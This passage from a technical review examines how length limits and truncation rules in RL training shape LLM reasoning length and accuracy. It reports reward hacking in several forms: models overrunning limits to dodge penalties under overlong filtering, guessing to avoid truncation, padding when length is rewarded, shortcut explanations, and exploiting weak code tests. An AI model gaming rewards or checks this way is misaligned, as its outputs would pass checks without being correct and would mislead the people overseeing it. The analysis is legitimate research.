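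*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* found that much steeper discounts lowered accuracy. On a 500-problem subset of MATH, a Llama-3.1-8B model scored 57.8% with no discount (γ = 1), 55.2% with γ = 0.999 and 47.9% with γ = 0.99. The last score was below the 50.4% it had scored before reinforcement learning. The reward halves about every 690 tokens at γ = 0.999 and every 69 tokens at γ = 0.99, and responses could run to 14,000 tokens.

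Unlike the discount that Ayoub and colleagues used, this one reduced each token's credit according to its distance from the end of the response, so early steps received almost no credit even when they led to the right answer. The model began to quickly abandon approaches that did not work immediately. Multiplying the whole response's reward by a single factor avoids this problem because early and late tokens still share the same advantage.

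*ExpThink* (2026) tested a rule between a limit and a discount, giving correct but overlong responses a fixed fraction of the full reward. When the fraction was zero, as under a hard limit, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to write very short responses and lost accuracy. A fraction of 0.3 recovered some of the lost accuracy. A fraction of 0.7 raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points on most benchmarks but made responses more than 50% longer.

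A discount can also reduce accuracy on tasks that take many steps. *ProCredit* (2026) applied a per-turn discount to rewards in models that act over many turns. The models took fewer turns at every level of difficulty but lost accuracy mainly on medium and hard tasks. *SHAPE* (2026) limits this loss by discounting longer segments of reasoning more heavily while ensuring that any correct solution receives a higher total reward than an incorrect one. A hard limit doesn't ensure this, because a correct solution that exceeds the limit scores the same as a wrong answer.

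## The treatment of truncated responses and the ways models exploit it

By default, a truncated response receives the same reward as a wrong answer. Some developers instead leave truncated responses out of the update, lower the reward gradually near the length limit, or exempt part of a failed response from the penalty. Each rule changes what a model gains by finishing, guessing or continuing to write, and some rules have made training worse.

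### Zero reward

Some recipes give wrong and truncated responses a reward of −1 instead of 0. In GRPO this makes no difference, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation cancels the change.

Zero reward favours shorter responses whenever wrong responses are longer than correct ones. *Cliff* (2026), which proposes a method for rewarding reasoning up to its first mistake, shows this by multiplying each rollout's advantage by its length and adding up the results. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the total is

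N_c × A_c × (L_c − L_w)

where N_c is the number of correct rollouts, A_c is the advantage of each, and L_c and L_w are the average lengths of correct and wrong rollouts. If the total is negative, the update favours shorter responses. Truncated responses count as wrong and have the maximum length, so they push L_w up. The gap can be large even under a generous limit. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, measured DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024 and found an average of about 7,600 tokens for correct responses and 19,400 for wrong ones.

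*Cliff* concludes that a model cannot exploit length under GRPO, because longer responses raise the reward only if they are more often correct. This argument depends on counting truncated responses as failures.

Giving truncated responses zero reward can still harm training. *DLER* (2025) found that truncation made rewards more variable and that a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model lost accuracy on AIME 2024 under GRPO. Normalizing advantages over the whole batch, instead of within each prompt's group, kept accuracy stable while responses continued to shorten. Some of the harm attributed to zero reward may therefore come from GRPO's within-group normalization.

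### Overlong filtering

Overlong filtering sets the advantage of every truncated response to 0, so that the update does not punish sound reasoning for running out of room. A finished response keeps the usual formula,

A_i = (r_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

but developers have to decide which rewards R contains. If they filter after computing the group statistics, R includes the zeros of the truncated responses. If they filter before, R contains only the rewards of finished responses.

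Take again the group of eight rollouts under an 8K limit, with three correct, two truncated and three that finish with wrong answers:

| Rollout | Zero reward | Filtering after | Filtering before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| Each truncated | −0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Each finished but wrong | −0.77 | −0.77 | −1.00 |

Under either kind of filtering, a truncated response does better than a wrong answer.

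The rules also differ in how strongly they encourage the model to finish. As before, p is the probability that a response finishes and q is the accuracy of finished responses. Let ∇p be the direction in which changing the model's weights raises p fastest, and ∇q the same for q. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, the average update for one prompt is:

| Rule | Average update |
|---|---|
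| Zero reward | p∇q + q∇p |
| Filtering after | p∇q + q(1 − p)∇p |
| Filtering before | p∇q |

If 60% of responses finish, filtering out truncated responses after computing the statistics leaves the incentive to finish 40% as strong as it is when truncated responses get zero reward. Filtering them out before computing the statistics removes that incentive. Training then favors anything that raises the accuracy of finished answers, including not finishing when the answer would probably be wrong.

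Suppose a model finishes all 100 attempts and gets 50 right. If 30 of the wrong attempts and 10 of the right ones instead run past the length limit, accuracy among finished answers rises from 50% to 67%, while accuracy over all 100 attempts falls to 40%.

### Skywork's ablation

He et al. compared all three rules in an 8K stage, starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, sampling 16 rollouts per prompt and keeping the other settings the same. They tried filtering because they wanted training to improve reasoning within the limit instead of merely shortening responses.

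| Result | Zero reward | Filtering after | Filtering before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation rate | fell | fell less | rose steadily |
| Overall training accuracy | rose | rose | fell |
| Accuracy of finished responses | fell sharply at first | fell sharply at first | rose |
| AIME 2024 accuracy at a 32K evaluation limit | same | same | same |

Filtering out truncated responses before computing the statistics made finished answers more accurate, but the model finished less often and solved fewer training problems overall, as the update formula predicts. He et al. call this "a form of reward hacking". They also suggest that the rising truncation rate left fewer responses to learn from.

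At 32K, where truncation is rare, the model trained this way was no more accurate than the others, so the higher accuracy of its finished answers during training did not carry over. Zero reward did no measurable harm to accuracy at 32K and produced shorter responses, and accuracy kept improving in the next stage. He and colleagues therefore kept zero reward in their final recipe, but the comparison covers only one model and one stage.

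### When filtering helps

Other teams found filtering useful. *DAPO* (2025) reports that adding overlong filtering to plain GRPO made training of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model more stable and raised its AIME 2024 accuracy from 30% to 36%.

The benefit seems to depend on the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared training with and without filtering in each stage of an 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K schedule. Filtering helped noticeably at 8K, where about 30% of responses were initially too long. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K, training without filtering gave better results:

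| Final stage, 32K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With filtering, tested at 32K | 70.2% | 62.3% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Without filtering, tested at 32K | 71.4% | 63.5% | 53.5% | 48.0% |
| With filtering, tested at 64K | 72.4% | 64.5% | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| Without filtering, tested at 64K | 73.0% | 64.8% | 54.5% | 48.7% |

The AIME differences are small, especially at 64K, but the difference on the newer programming problems is about three points. These results do not support DeepCoder's earlier report that filtering helps a model use a longer evaluation limit. Both versions of the final stage started from a model trained with filtering, so they show the effect of changing the rule late in training, not of avoiding filtering throughout. NVIDIA later made a similar switch from filtering to zero reward in Nemotron-Cascade.

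*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) also found that filtering had a substantial benefit with an 8K limit and a much smaller one with a 20K limit, using Qwen3-8B and its base version. The responses truncated at 20K were more often repetitive or failed to end, while more of those truncated at 8K were unfinished extended reasoning. This suggests that filtering helps when the limit cuts off a lot of sound reasoning and helps little when most truncated responses are bad.

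This doesn't explain why He and colleagues saw no benefit at 8K. They started from a different model, and how samples are filtered may also matter. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* describes masking the whole sample, which could mean filtering it out before or after computing the group statistics.

Filtering truncated responses can also remove too much. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a run in which many sound responses regularly reached the length limit. Filtering discarded most of the batch, leaving too few responses per group to compare, and the reward stopped improving. Raising the limit fixed the problem.

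The truncation rate strongly affects how often each rule provides a training signal. Suppose that each prompt gets eight rollouts and half of the finished answers are correct. If 30% of responses are truncated, filtering them out before computing the group statistics leaves a usable mix of right and wrong answers in 94% of groups, compared with 97% under zero reward. If 80% are truncated, the shares fall to 31% with filtering and 57% with zero reward. If every response in a group is truncated, neither rule provides a signal, which *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) calls accuracy-reward starvation.

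### DAPO's soft penalty

The soft penalty in *DAPO* grows as a response approaches the limit. If L_max is the limit and L_cache is the width of the penalty zone before it, a response of L tokens receives an extra reward of

- 0 if L ≤ L_max − L_cache
- (L_max − L_cache − L) / L_cache if L_max − L_cache < L ≤ L_max
- −1 if L > L_max

This is added to a reward of 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. The DAPO run had a limit of 20,480 tokens and a penalty zone of 4,096, which gives these totals:

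| Response length | Extra reward | Total if correct | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 16,384 tokens | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 17,408 tokens | −0.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| 18,432 tokens | −0.50 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| 19,456 tokens | −0.75 | 0.25 | −1.75 |
| truncated at 20,480 tokens | −1 | no answer to score | −2 |

A correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, regardless of length. A response that runs slightly into the penalty zone loses only a little, whereas it would have earned nothing under a hard limit at 16,384 tokens. The penalty also gives long wrong answers a lower reward than short ones, and a truncated response earns less than a short wrong answer. The last row applies only if truncated responses stay in the update. If the run also filters them out, the penalty affects only responses that finish inside the penalty zone.

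Adding the soft penalty raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 38% to 41%, or about one more problem out of 30. The run already used filtering and a looser restriction on policy updates, so the gain from the penalty could differ in another training recipe.

Truncated responses can also be rewarded if the verifier can grade unfinished work. *FrogNano* (2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter coding agent, gave a reward of 0.5 when the agent had solved the task but then ran out of tokens, turns or time, and 0 for unsuccessful attempts. This works because a coding agent can leave a working solution in place before it stops, whereas a truncated mathematics response usually has no final answer to check.

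### Step-level advantage selection

Zero reward penalizes every token of a failed response, and filtering spares them all. Step-level advantage selection, which Wang and colleagues introduced in April 2026, spares only the steps in which the model was most confident. It splits each response into steps at blank lines and scores each step by the average log-probability that the model assigned to its tokens:

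c_j = (1/n_j) × Σ log π(token | prompt and preceding text)

where n_j is the number of tokens in step j and π is the probability under the current model. In failed responses, the method sets the advantage of the most confident 30% of steps to 0. The rest keep their negative advantage. In correct responses it sets the least confident 30% to 0, so that the update does not reinforce hesitation or unnecessary checking.

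The rule applies to every response that the verifier rejects, including those with a wrong final answer, so it does not require checking whether truncation caused the failure.

Wang and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview for 500 steps with a 4K limit and tested it with an 8K limit. These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
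| Starting model | 52.4% | 5,118 |
| GRPO with zero reward | 53.6% | 3,775 |
| Step-level selection, correct responses only | 53.9% | 3,366 |
| Step-level selection, random steps | 53.4% | 3,455 |
| Step-level selection, full method | 54.5% | 3,407 |

The full method beat plain GRPO by 0.9 points and shortened responses by about another 10%. Wang and colleagues used AIME 2024 both to choose the checkpoint and to test it, but the advantage is still 0.9 points without that benchmark. Sparing steps in failed responses accounts for 0.6 points. Choosing steps at random was slightly worse than plain GRPO, so the benefit does not come merely from ignoring some tokens.

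The method assumes that confidence indicates good reasoning. On 8,000 responses to MATH problems, its ranking of steps agreed closely with that of a separate model trained to grade reasoning steps, scoring 0.90 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect agreement. But models can also be very confident when they repeat themselves, so the rule might protect repetitive text in responses that never end. The method also made each training step about 17% slower. Wang and colleagues tested only one starting model and one training limit, so it is unclear how much the method would help in a staged schedule.

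### Running past the limit to avoid a penalty

In the ablation by He and colleagues, removing truncated responses before computing the statistics made truncation more common, while finished answers became more accurate. This is the pattern the exploit should produce. Comparing truncation rates on easy and hard problems would test the inference that the model overran mainly on problems it would otherwise have got wrong.

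*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) tests a more selective filter on coding models. The filter spares a truncated response only if it isn't known to be incorrect and its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them. Of the responses that qualify, it spares only a chosen share. Sparing more of them made responses grow faster and settle closer to the limit, and sparing 30% had nearly the same effect on growth as sparing them all. Sparing more also led to an earlier but lower first peak in performance. Much of the effect on length thus remained even though the filter didn't spare obviously repetitive responses.

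Filtering may still reduce the number of responses that hit the length limit because they repeat themselves without stopping. When *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* trained instruction-tuned models without filtering, these responses made up a growing share of the truncated ones. With filtering, that share fell and stayed low. This does not necessarily mean there were fewer repetitive responses, because filtering can also increase the number of long, non-repetitive ones.

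### Stopping early with a guess

When truncated responses receive zero reward, a model about to reach the length limit loses nothing by guessing. A guess that is right 5% of the time earns 0.05 on average, while continuing into truncation earns 0. The soft penalty strengthens this incentive when truncated responses stay in the update. Stopping before the penalty zone with a wrong answer earns −1 instead of −2, and this 1-point gain is half the difference in reward between a wrong answer and a correct one.

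Filtering out truncated responses before computing the group statistics has the opposite effect. A truncated response gets an advantage of 0, while a guess gets a negative advantage on average if it is less likely to be right than the group's average finished answer. Filtering first therefore discourages guessing but gives the model more reason to overrun the length limit.

The models in these experiments may guess to avoid truncation, but this is unconfirmed. In the Skywork run, the accuracy of finished answers fell early on, which is consistent with guessing, but the same fall would occur if the model began to finish harder problems within the limit. He and colleagues did not measure how often answers appeared without a supporting derivation, which would be more direct evidence.

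Something similar has happened without a tight length limit. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) rewarded a model for matching the correct true-or-false label. The model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became almost meaningless text followed by a bare label. With only two possible labels, even a blind guess is often right. AIME answers are whole numbers of up to three digits, so a blind guess is rarely right, though a guess based on partial working might be.

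### Writing more when length earns a reward

The experiments by Chen, Min and colleagues, published in March 2025 as part of a project called STILL, tested the opposite incentive. One of their rewards was

R = L/L_max + C

where L is the length of the response, L_max is the maximum length, and C is 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. A correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one. But on a problem the model cannot solve, a wrong answer that uses a quarter of the available length earns −0.75, whereas one that runs to the limit earns 0. If every response in a group is wrong, the only thing left to learn is to write more.

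They also tried four indirect ways of encouraging longer reasoning:

- training only on questions where correct responses were longer on average than wrong ones
- training on a question's longest correct and shortest wrong responses when the correct one was longer
- rewarding words associated with checking and changing approach, such as "wait" and "verify", up to a maximum of 20
- leaving truncated responses out of training

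All five methods lengthened responses. The direct length reward had the largest effect, and leaving out truncated responses had a fairly small effect. Accuracy fell under every method except the reward for using checking words. Chen, Min and colleagues inspected the responses and found that fewer finished as length increased, so more questions went unanswered. They describe this as reward hacking.

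They observed longer responses, fewer completed answers and lower accuracy, but did not show that the added text was padding or repetition. Both are plausible because the formula rewards every token equally, whatever its content, but the extra tokens could also have been genuine reasoning that was unproductive.

### Loss of exploration under a soft penalty

In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence against the soft penalty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model in a single stage with a limit of about 16K tokens. They repeated the run with a DAPO-style penalty on the last 4K tokens, then again with both the penalty and a more forgiving verifier. Each run lasted more than 3,000 steps.

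| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 55% | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| With soft penalty | 50% | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| With soft penalty and more forgiving verifier | 45% | 0.5 to 0.6 |

Entropy measures how varied the model's choices of next token are. When it is low, repeated attempts at a problem are likely to be similar, so training has fewer alternatives to compare. He, Qu and colleagues argue that the penalty pushed the model towards short responses before it had explored which kinds of reasoning worked.

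The observed drop in entropy may have lowered accuracy, but this is conjecture. It is also unclear why the accuracy curves separated only after about 2,000 steps. By step 1,000, the average response without the penalty had already fallen to between 4,000 and 5,000 tokens, far below the penalty zone. A few very long responses may have had a large effect, or the effects of early changes may have become visible only later. No run used the more forgiving verifier without the penalty, so the verifier's separate effect is unknown.

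This result differs from the three-point gain in *DAPO*, which used a higher limit and a much larger model with no earlier training on long reasoning. Losing exploration isn't necessarily an exploit, since the model may have settled too early on one way of earning the reward.

### Whether a short limit protects the verifier

A short length limit might make it harder for a model to exploit mistakes in the verifier. In programming, for example, a model could use a long chain of thought to work out which cases the tests cover and then write code that handles only those. *DLER* describes truncation as simple enough to alleviate reward hacking, but that comment is about the design of length penalties and does not show that truncation keeps models from exploiting weak tests.

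Chen and colleagues tested the effect of a weak verifier by adding programming problems, some from DeepCoder's training set, whose tests accepted some incorrect solutions. Accuracy on properly tested problems dropped suddenly partway through training. They suspect the model learned to ignore unusual cases or to write brute-force programs that were too slow for larger inputs. The experiment shows that weak tests can damage training, but it did not compare length limits, so it does not show whether a short limit would reduce the damage.

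None of the other experiments on truncation rules compared how often models exploited the verifier under short and long limits either, so they provide no direct evidence for or against the idea.

A short limit could even make the problem worse, because shortcuts often take fewer tokens than proper solutions. If a proper solution takes 12,000 tokens and a brute-force one that passes the weak tests takes 3,000, only the brute-force solution can earn a reward under an 8K limit. The content-moderation model's shortcut was also brief.

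Researchers could test this directly by training copies of the same model on the same weakly tested problems, one with a limit of 8K tokens and the other with a limit of 24K. They would then run every accepted program on a complete set of tests and compare how many incorrect ones each model had got past the original verifier.

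## What happens under a short limit

Whether a limit is short depends on how long the starting model's responses are. An 8K-token limit at first truncated about 40% of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B's responses. A 24K limit was about as tight for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models, while even 8K left plenty of room for rStar2-Agent.

### The first stage at 8K

He et al. attribute most of the rise in Skywork-OR1-Math-7B's training accuracy over the first 100 steps to a sharp fall in the truncation rate, as the model learned to finish its responses within the length limit. The accuracy of finished responses began to recover only afterwards, and only slightly.

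By the end of the stage, the model's average response on AIME 2024 had shrunk from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, with roughly the same accuracy. The evaluation limit was 32K, so the model had learned to reason more briefly even when it had room for longer responses. Its average length was also well below the training limit.

The missing tokens may have been useless, or other gains from training may have made up for their loss. He and colleagues compared the model with its starting point before this training. A model trained for the same number of steps under a longer limit might have improved.

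During the 8K stage, AceReason-Nemotron-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell below that of the starting model and took roughly 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover. By the end of the stage, the model scored about 55%, compared with 55.5% at the start, and its training responses had shortened to an average of about 4,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues used no length penalty, so the pressure to shorten came from the 8K limit.

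NVIDIA's recovery looks far slower than Skywork's, but Skywork tracked the accuracy of finished responses to training problems, while NVIDIA tracked accuracy on a test. Each training step also covered 4,096 responses in Skywork's 8K comparison runs and only 1,024 in NVIDIA's first stage.

NVIDIA's training problems were probably also harder to solve within 8K tokens, because the team had dropped problems that DeepSeek-R1 could answer in under 2,000 tokens and kept only some of those that took 2,000 to 4,000.

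Other teams have seen accuracy fall under a short limit. Light-R1 reports an early decline at 8K tokens, and GLM-4.5, which covers a much larger model, reports a loss that later training did not reverse.

### A 4K limit with no length reward

Methods for making reasoning more concise often combine a reward for brevity with a short training limit, so it is hard to tell which of the two shortens the responses. Wang, Yu and colleagues tested the limit alone in a plain GRPO run with a 4K limit and a reward only for correct answers, which they compared with step-level selection.

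They also compared it with three methods built for brevity, all starting from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview and using a 4K limit. L1-Max trains a model to stay within a stated maximum length. LAPO-I learns a suitable length from successful solutions, and ThinkPrune-4k tightens the limit in steps. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks and three general ones, with an evaluation limit of 8K:

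| Training | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics tokens | General accuracy | General tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.4% | 5,118 | 37.4% | 4,416 |
| Plain GRPO at 4K | 53.6% | 3,775 | 36.6% | 2,496 |
| L1-Max | 48.0% | 1,828 | 37.2% | 2,242 |
| LAPO-I | 53.3% | 4,127 | 37.8% | 3,331 |
| ThinkPrune-4k | 53.4% | 4,004 | 37.6% | 3,127 |

Plain GRPO shortened mathematics responses by 26%, slightly more than LAPO-I and ThinkPrune-4k did, and was about as accurate. Only L1-Max produced much shorter responses, and it lost more than four points of accuracy. Much of the shortening that researchers credit to length rewards could therefore come from the training limit.

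The 1.2-point gain in mathematics accuracy shrinks to 0.3 points without AIME 2024, which was also used to choose the checkpoint. Accuracy fell on three of the other four benchmarks. The 8K evaluation limit also lowered the starting model's accuracy, which was 33.8% on AIME 2024 here and 43.1% in its developers' own evaluation. Some of the benefit of shorter responses may be that more of them fit within the limit, and the test does not show how the shortened model would perform at 32K.

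The loss on general reasoning came almost entirely from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Responses shrank by 69%, from 4,860 tokens to 1,515, and accuracy fell from 35.7% to 32.5%. The model had learned to write shorter responses by training only on mathematics, and it did the same on science questions, although training had not tested whether shorter responses would reduce accuracy on them.

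The results in the table also look favourable because the researchers picked the checkpoint with the best combination of accuracy and length. As training went on, responses kept getting shorter while accuracy fluctuated and gradually declined. Entropy also dropped rapidly.

AceReason-Nemotron-7B did the opposite and regained accuracy as its short stage continued. Several differences could explain this:

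- A 4K limit is tighter than an 8K one.
- DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview had already trained on the same 40,000 problems, so it had less left to learn from them.
- Chen and colleagues made exactly one update per batch of rollouts, after finding that two or four made entropy collapse within about 100 steps.

No experiment separates these explanations. The penalty on sound but truncated reasoning would also weigh more heavily at 4K.

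### Length adaptation and reasoning refinement

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, divide this kind of training into two phases. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model on mathematics, allowing rollouts of up to 16K tokens but rewarding only correct answers of at most 4,000 tokens.

In the first phase, length adaptation, the average rollout length fell from about 6,000 tokens to about 2,000, and entropy also fell. In the second phase, reasoning refinement, length stayed nearly flat while accuracy recovered or kept improving, and entropy rose again. Three other rewards that favour short answers produced the same two phases. The pattern matches Skywork's first stage, where truncation fell before the accuracy of finished responses began to rise.

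The accuracy a model appears to lose in the first phase depends on the evaluation limit. With a limit of 2K tokens, the most aggressive length reward did best because more answers fit. Evaluation at 32K showed that the same reward had made the model worse at reasoning. Under a milder reward, accuracy at 32K fell during adaptation and recovered during refinement. A developer who tests only under a short limit could therefore miss the decline in reasoning.

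The second phase does not always occur. When Wu and colleagues trained only on problems that the model solved in at most half of its attempts, entropy rose sharply, responses became extremely short and accuracy fell. Training only on the easier problems was stable and gave about the same accuracy on AIME 2025 as training on all the problems.

Wu and colleagues think the model succeeds too rarely on hard problems, so it learns mainly to keep its responses short. GRPO amplifies this effect by giving extra weight to rare successes. The same effect may have slowed AceReason-Nemotron's recovery, since its problems were harder.

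One run by Wu and colleagues also supports the suspicion that models exploit overlong filtering. They excluded every response over 4,000 tokens from the update, and after about 200 steps the model began to write overlong responses. Rollouts ran to 16K tokens, so the verifier could still grade these responses, and nearly all were wrong. This is better evidence than the Skywork ablation, where overlong responses were cut off before the verifier could check their final answers.

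Cutting rollouts off at 4K tokens gave a better balance of accuracy and length than letting them run to 16K with a 4K target. Both setups rewarded nearly the same responses, but wrong rollouts averaged about 4,000 tokens with the cutoff and 6,000 with the target. Wu and colleagues suggest that the smaller length gap between correct and wrong responses made training less likely to reinforce shortness itself.

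### Staying at 8K while responses grow

The rStar2-Agent run had no long reasoning to compress. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that its average training response grew from about 1,000 tokens to 4,000 during the 8K stage. Accuracy rose from 0% to 64.2% on AIME 2025 and also improved greatly on AIME 2024.

As responses grew, the truncation rate passed 10% several times. The team kept the limit at 8K to encourage more efficient reasoning, although developers often take such a rate as a sign that the limit is too low. Each time, the rate came back down within a few steps and test scores kept improving.

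A temporary rise in truncation is therefore not enough reason to end a stage. However, these rises were much smaller than the 40% truncation that Skywork started with. Also, no comparison run raised the limit at the first rise, so waiting may not have helped.

The run also used a sampling rule that favours concise solutions. For each problem, Shang and colleagues generated 32 rollouts and trained on 16, choosing correct ones with few coding errors or formatting problems. They say this rule made the short limit workable.

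### Nemotron-Cascade's three limits

For its 8-billion-parameter models, NVIDIA planned each stage of mathematics training around a different effect on length. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, give these purposes and results:

| Length limit | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 24K | Compress overlong reasoning | Truncation fell to about 15% within roughly 100 steps |
| 32K | Stabilise length | Models adapted to the new limit and passed their earlier accuracy |
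| 40K | Extend reasoning on hard problems | Accuracy on hard AIME problems rose from 30% to 40% |

The 24K stage was meant to stop models from running out of tokens before reaching an answer. It also brought the average training response of different starting models to around 16K tokens, so the later stages could use nearly the same settings for each model. NVIDIA applied the recipe to five different 8-billion-parameter checkpoints, and all reached about 90% on AIME 2024 within 500 steps.

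Overlong filtering made almost no difference at 24K in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, but that model had already trained at 8K and 16K. Nemotron-Cascade started at 24K, which was a tight limit for it, so NVIDIA used filtering at that stage to avoid a sharp drop in accuracy.

The truncation rate fell despite the filtering, probably because wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones even among finished responses.

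After the first stage, some models began the 32K stage with only 5% of their responses truncated, and others with about 10%. This variation was one reason NVIDIA switched from filtering out truncated responses to giving them zero reward at 32K.

NVIDIA sorted AIME problems into easy, medium and hard by how often an early checkpoint had solved them. By the end of the 32K stage, the models solved 99% of the easy problems and 85% of the medium ones, but less than 30% of the hard ones. They were not using all of the 64K tokens allowed in evaluation. The 40K stage therefore rewarded longer reasoning than the models had been able to practise in the 32K stage.

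The improvement on hard problems fits this explanation, but the 40K stage also gave the models more training, and NVIDIA did not report a comparison run that did those steps at 32K. The hard group is probably small, because the models already scored above 70% on both AIME sets before mathematics training. A 10-point gain may therefore be only one or two problems.

Over the whole schedule, the main 8-billion-parameter model improved from 86.2% to 90.2% on AIME 2024 and from 75.2% to 81.9% on AIME 2025. The 14-billion-parameter model, which skipped the 24K stage, gained about one point on each.

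### What the model stops writing

A length limit cuts text regardless of its content, so it can remove repetition, filler or useful checks. Shang and colleagues found that many of rStar2-Agent's overlong responses were repetitive. When they tried overlong filtering, the share of overlong responses increased, perhaps because the model was no longer penalized for repeating itself. Giving these responses zero reward brought the share back down. In this case, the limit seems to have removed text that wasn't useful.

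The team also tried to reduce repetition directly by making correct rollouts with repeated phrases less likely to enter the update. This hurt the model's reasoning scores. The researchers inspected the rejected rollouts and found that some of the repetition was useful. For example, a model might run nearly the same code twice with different inputs to check a result. A length limit is unlikely to distinguish needless repetition from checking any better than a detector built to find repetition.

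Wu and colleagues printed examples from before and after training. When asked for the number of ways to choose 28 items from 31, the original model wrote phrases such as "Hmm" and "Let me think", restated the formula and worked through a long division. The trained model's shorter response lost mostly filler. It simplified the calculation by using the fact that choosing 28 items is equivalent to leaving out 3, and it still checked the final division.

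On an easier problem about the volume of a cone, the original model computed the answer and then checked it with a second method, while the trained model computed it once and stopped. Both answers were correct, but training had removed a check along with the filler.

Training only on hard problems removed much more. One problem was to find the area covered by a disk of radius 1 as its centre moves along a segment of length 5. The area is 5 × 2 + π, or about 13.1, because the disk sweeps out a rectangle with a half-disk at each end. The collapsed model answered 3, the area of the disk alone. A model trained on easier problems worked through the geometry, checked it and answered 13.

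The researchers chose these few examples to illustrate their argument. None of the teams counted how often models checked their work before and after a short stage, so it is unknown how much of the lost text is usually filler and how much is checking.

### Responses that are too short or too long

Removing useful text should eventually lower accuracy, but long responses can lower it too. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained many versions of three small models with length penalties of different strengths. In most cases, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. The best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000.

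To find out why, Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and measured how often the most common answer was correct and what share of the samples disagreed with it. Suppose a model answers a problem 64 times, giving the right answer 40 times and various wrong answers the other 24 times. Its most common answer is correct, but a single attempt succeeds only 62.5% of the time.

As responses grew longer, the most common answer was correct on more problems, but individual attempts strayed from it more often. Long responses often failed for this reason. For two of the three models, very short responses also gave scattered answers, but the most common answer was less likely to be correct because the model had stopped before its attempts converged on any answer.

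Accuracy still declined at long lengths when Nohara and colleagues doubled the evaluation limit to 64K, so truncation during the test does not explain the decline. But the best length depends on the problem. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, the two Qwen3 models became steadily more accurate as responses got longer.

This result may explain why Skywork's accuracy did not change. If the starting model's responses were longer than the best length, cutting them by more than half could have reduced the scatter enough to make up for the lost text. But Nohara and colleagues shortened responses with penalties under a fixed 16K limit, and a short limit may have a different effect.

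If shorter responses scatter less, a model might become more reliable on each attempt while solving fewer different problems over several attempts. Wu and colleagues' results for Qwen3 models on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 show a hint of this. They trained each model to write less, with limits such as 8K for the smallest and 16K for the 4B-Thinking model:

| Model | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 8 attempts | Average tokens |
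|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 13.3% to 24.6% | 8 to 11 | 14,900 to 8,900 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.0% to 38.8% | 18 to 18 | 17,700 to 11,200 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 45.4% to 46.7% | 20 to 21 | 9,100 to 4,800 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 75.8% to 76.3% | 27 to 26 | 20,900 to 16,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.8% to 67.1% | 26 to 25 | 17,900 to 12,800 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 60.8% to 60.8% | 25 to 23 | 6,900 to 5,100 |

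Average accuracy held steady or rose for every model. Before training, three models had solved more problems at least once than the others, and each of the three solved one or two fewer afterwards. Changes this small could be chance, but average accuracy alone would not reveal such a loss. Later stages with longer limits depend most on the model occasionally solving the hardest problems.

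## What happens when the limit is raised

When developers raise the length limit, responses usually get longer and more accurate, even though the reward does not favour length itself. Training now reinforces correct rollouts that the old limit would have cut off, including those for harder problems that previously gave no training signal.

Penalizing wrong answers can also make responses longer. Setlur, Yang and colleagues explain in *e3* (2025) that a finished wrong response includes the end marker, so penalizing the response makes that marker less probable along with the other tokens. The model then becomes more likely to continue after a doubtful answer, for example by writing "Wait" and checking it. A truncated response has no end marker, so penalizing it does not have this effect. Raising the limit lets more wrong responses finish, which should strengthen the tendency to continue.

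Setlur and colleagues tested the explanation on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. When they trained without the updates from wrong answers, response length and the number of attempts per response stopped growing, and accuracy fell.

Longer responses help only if the model can use the extra tokens. Llama-3.2-3B can check a Countdown equation more easily than it can find one, and its accuracy on Countdown rose as the training limit went from 512 to 2,048 tokens. A higher limit helped much less on long multiplication, where the model rarely checked its work. After fine-tuning on examples that included checks, the model benefited more from the higher limit on multiplication too.

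### AceReason-Nemotron's move from 8K to 16K

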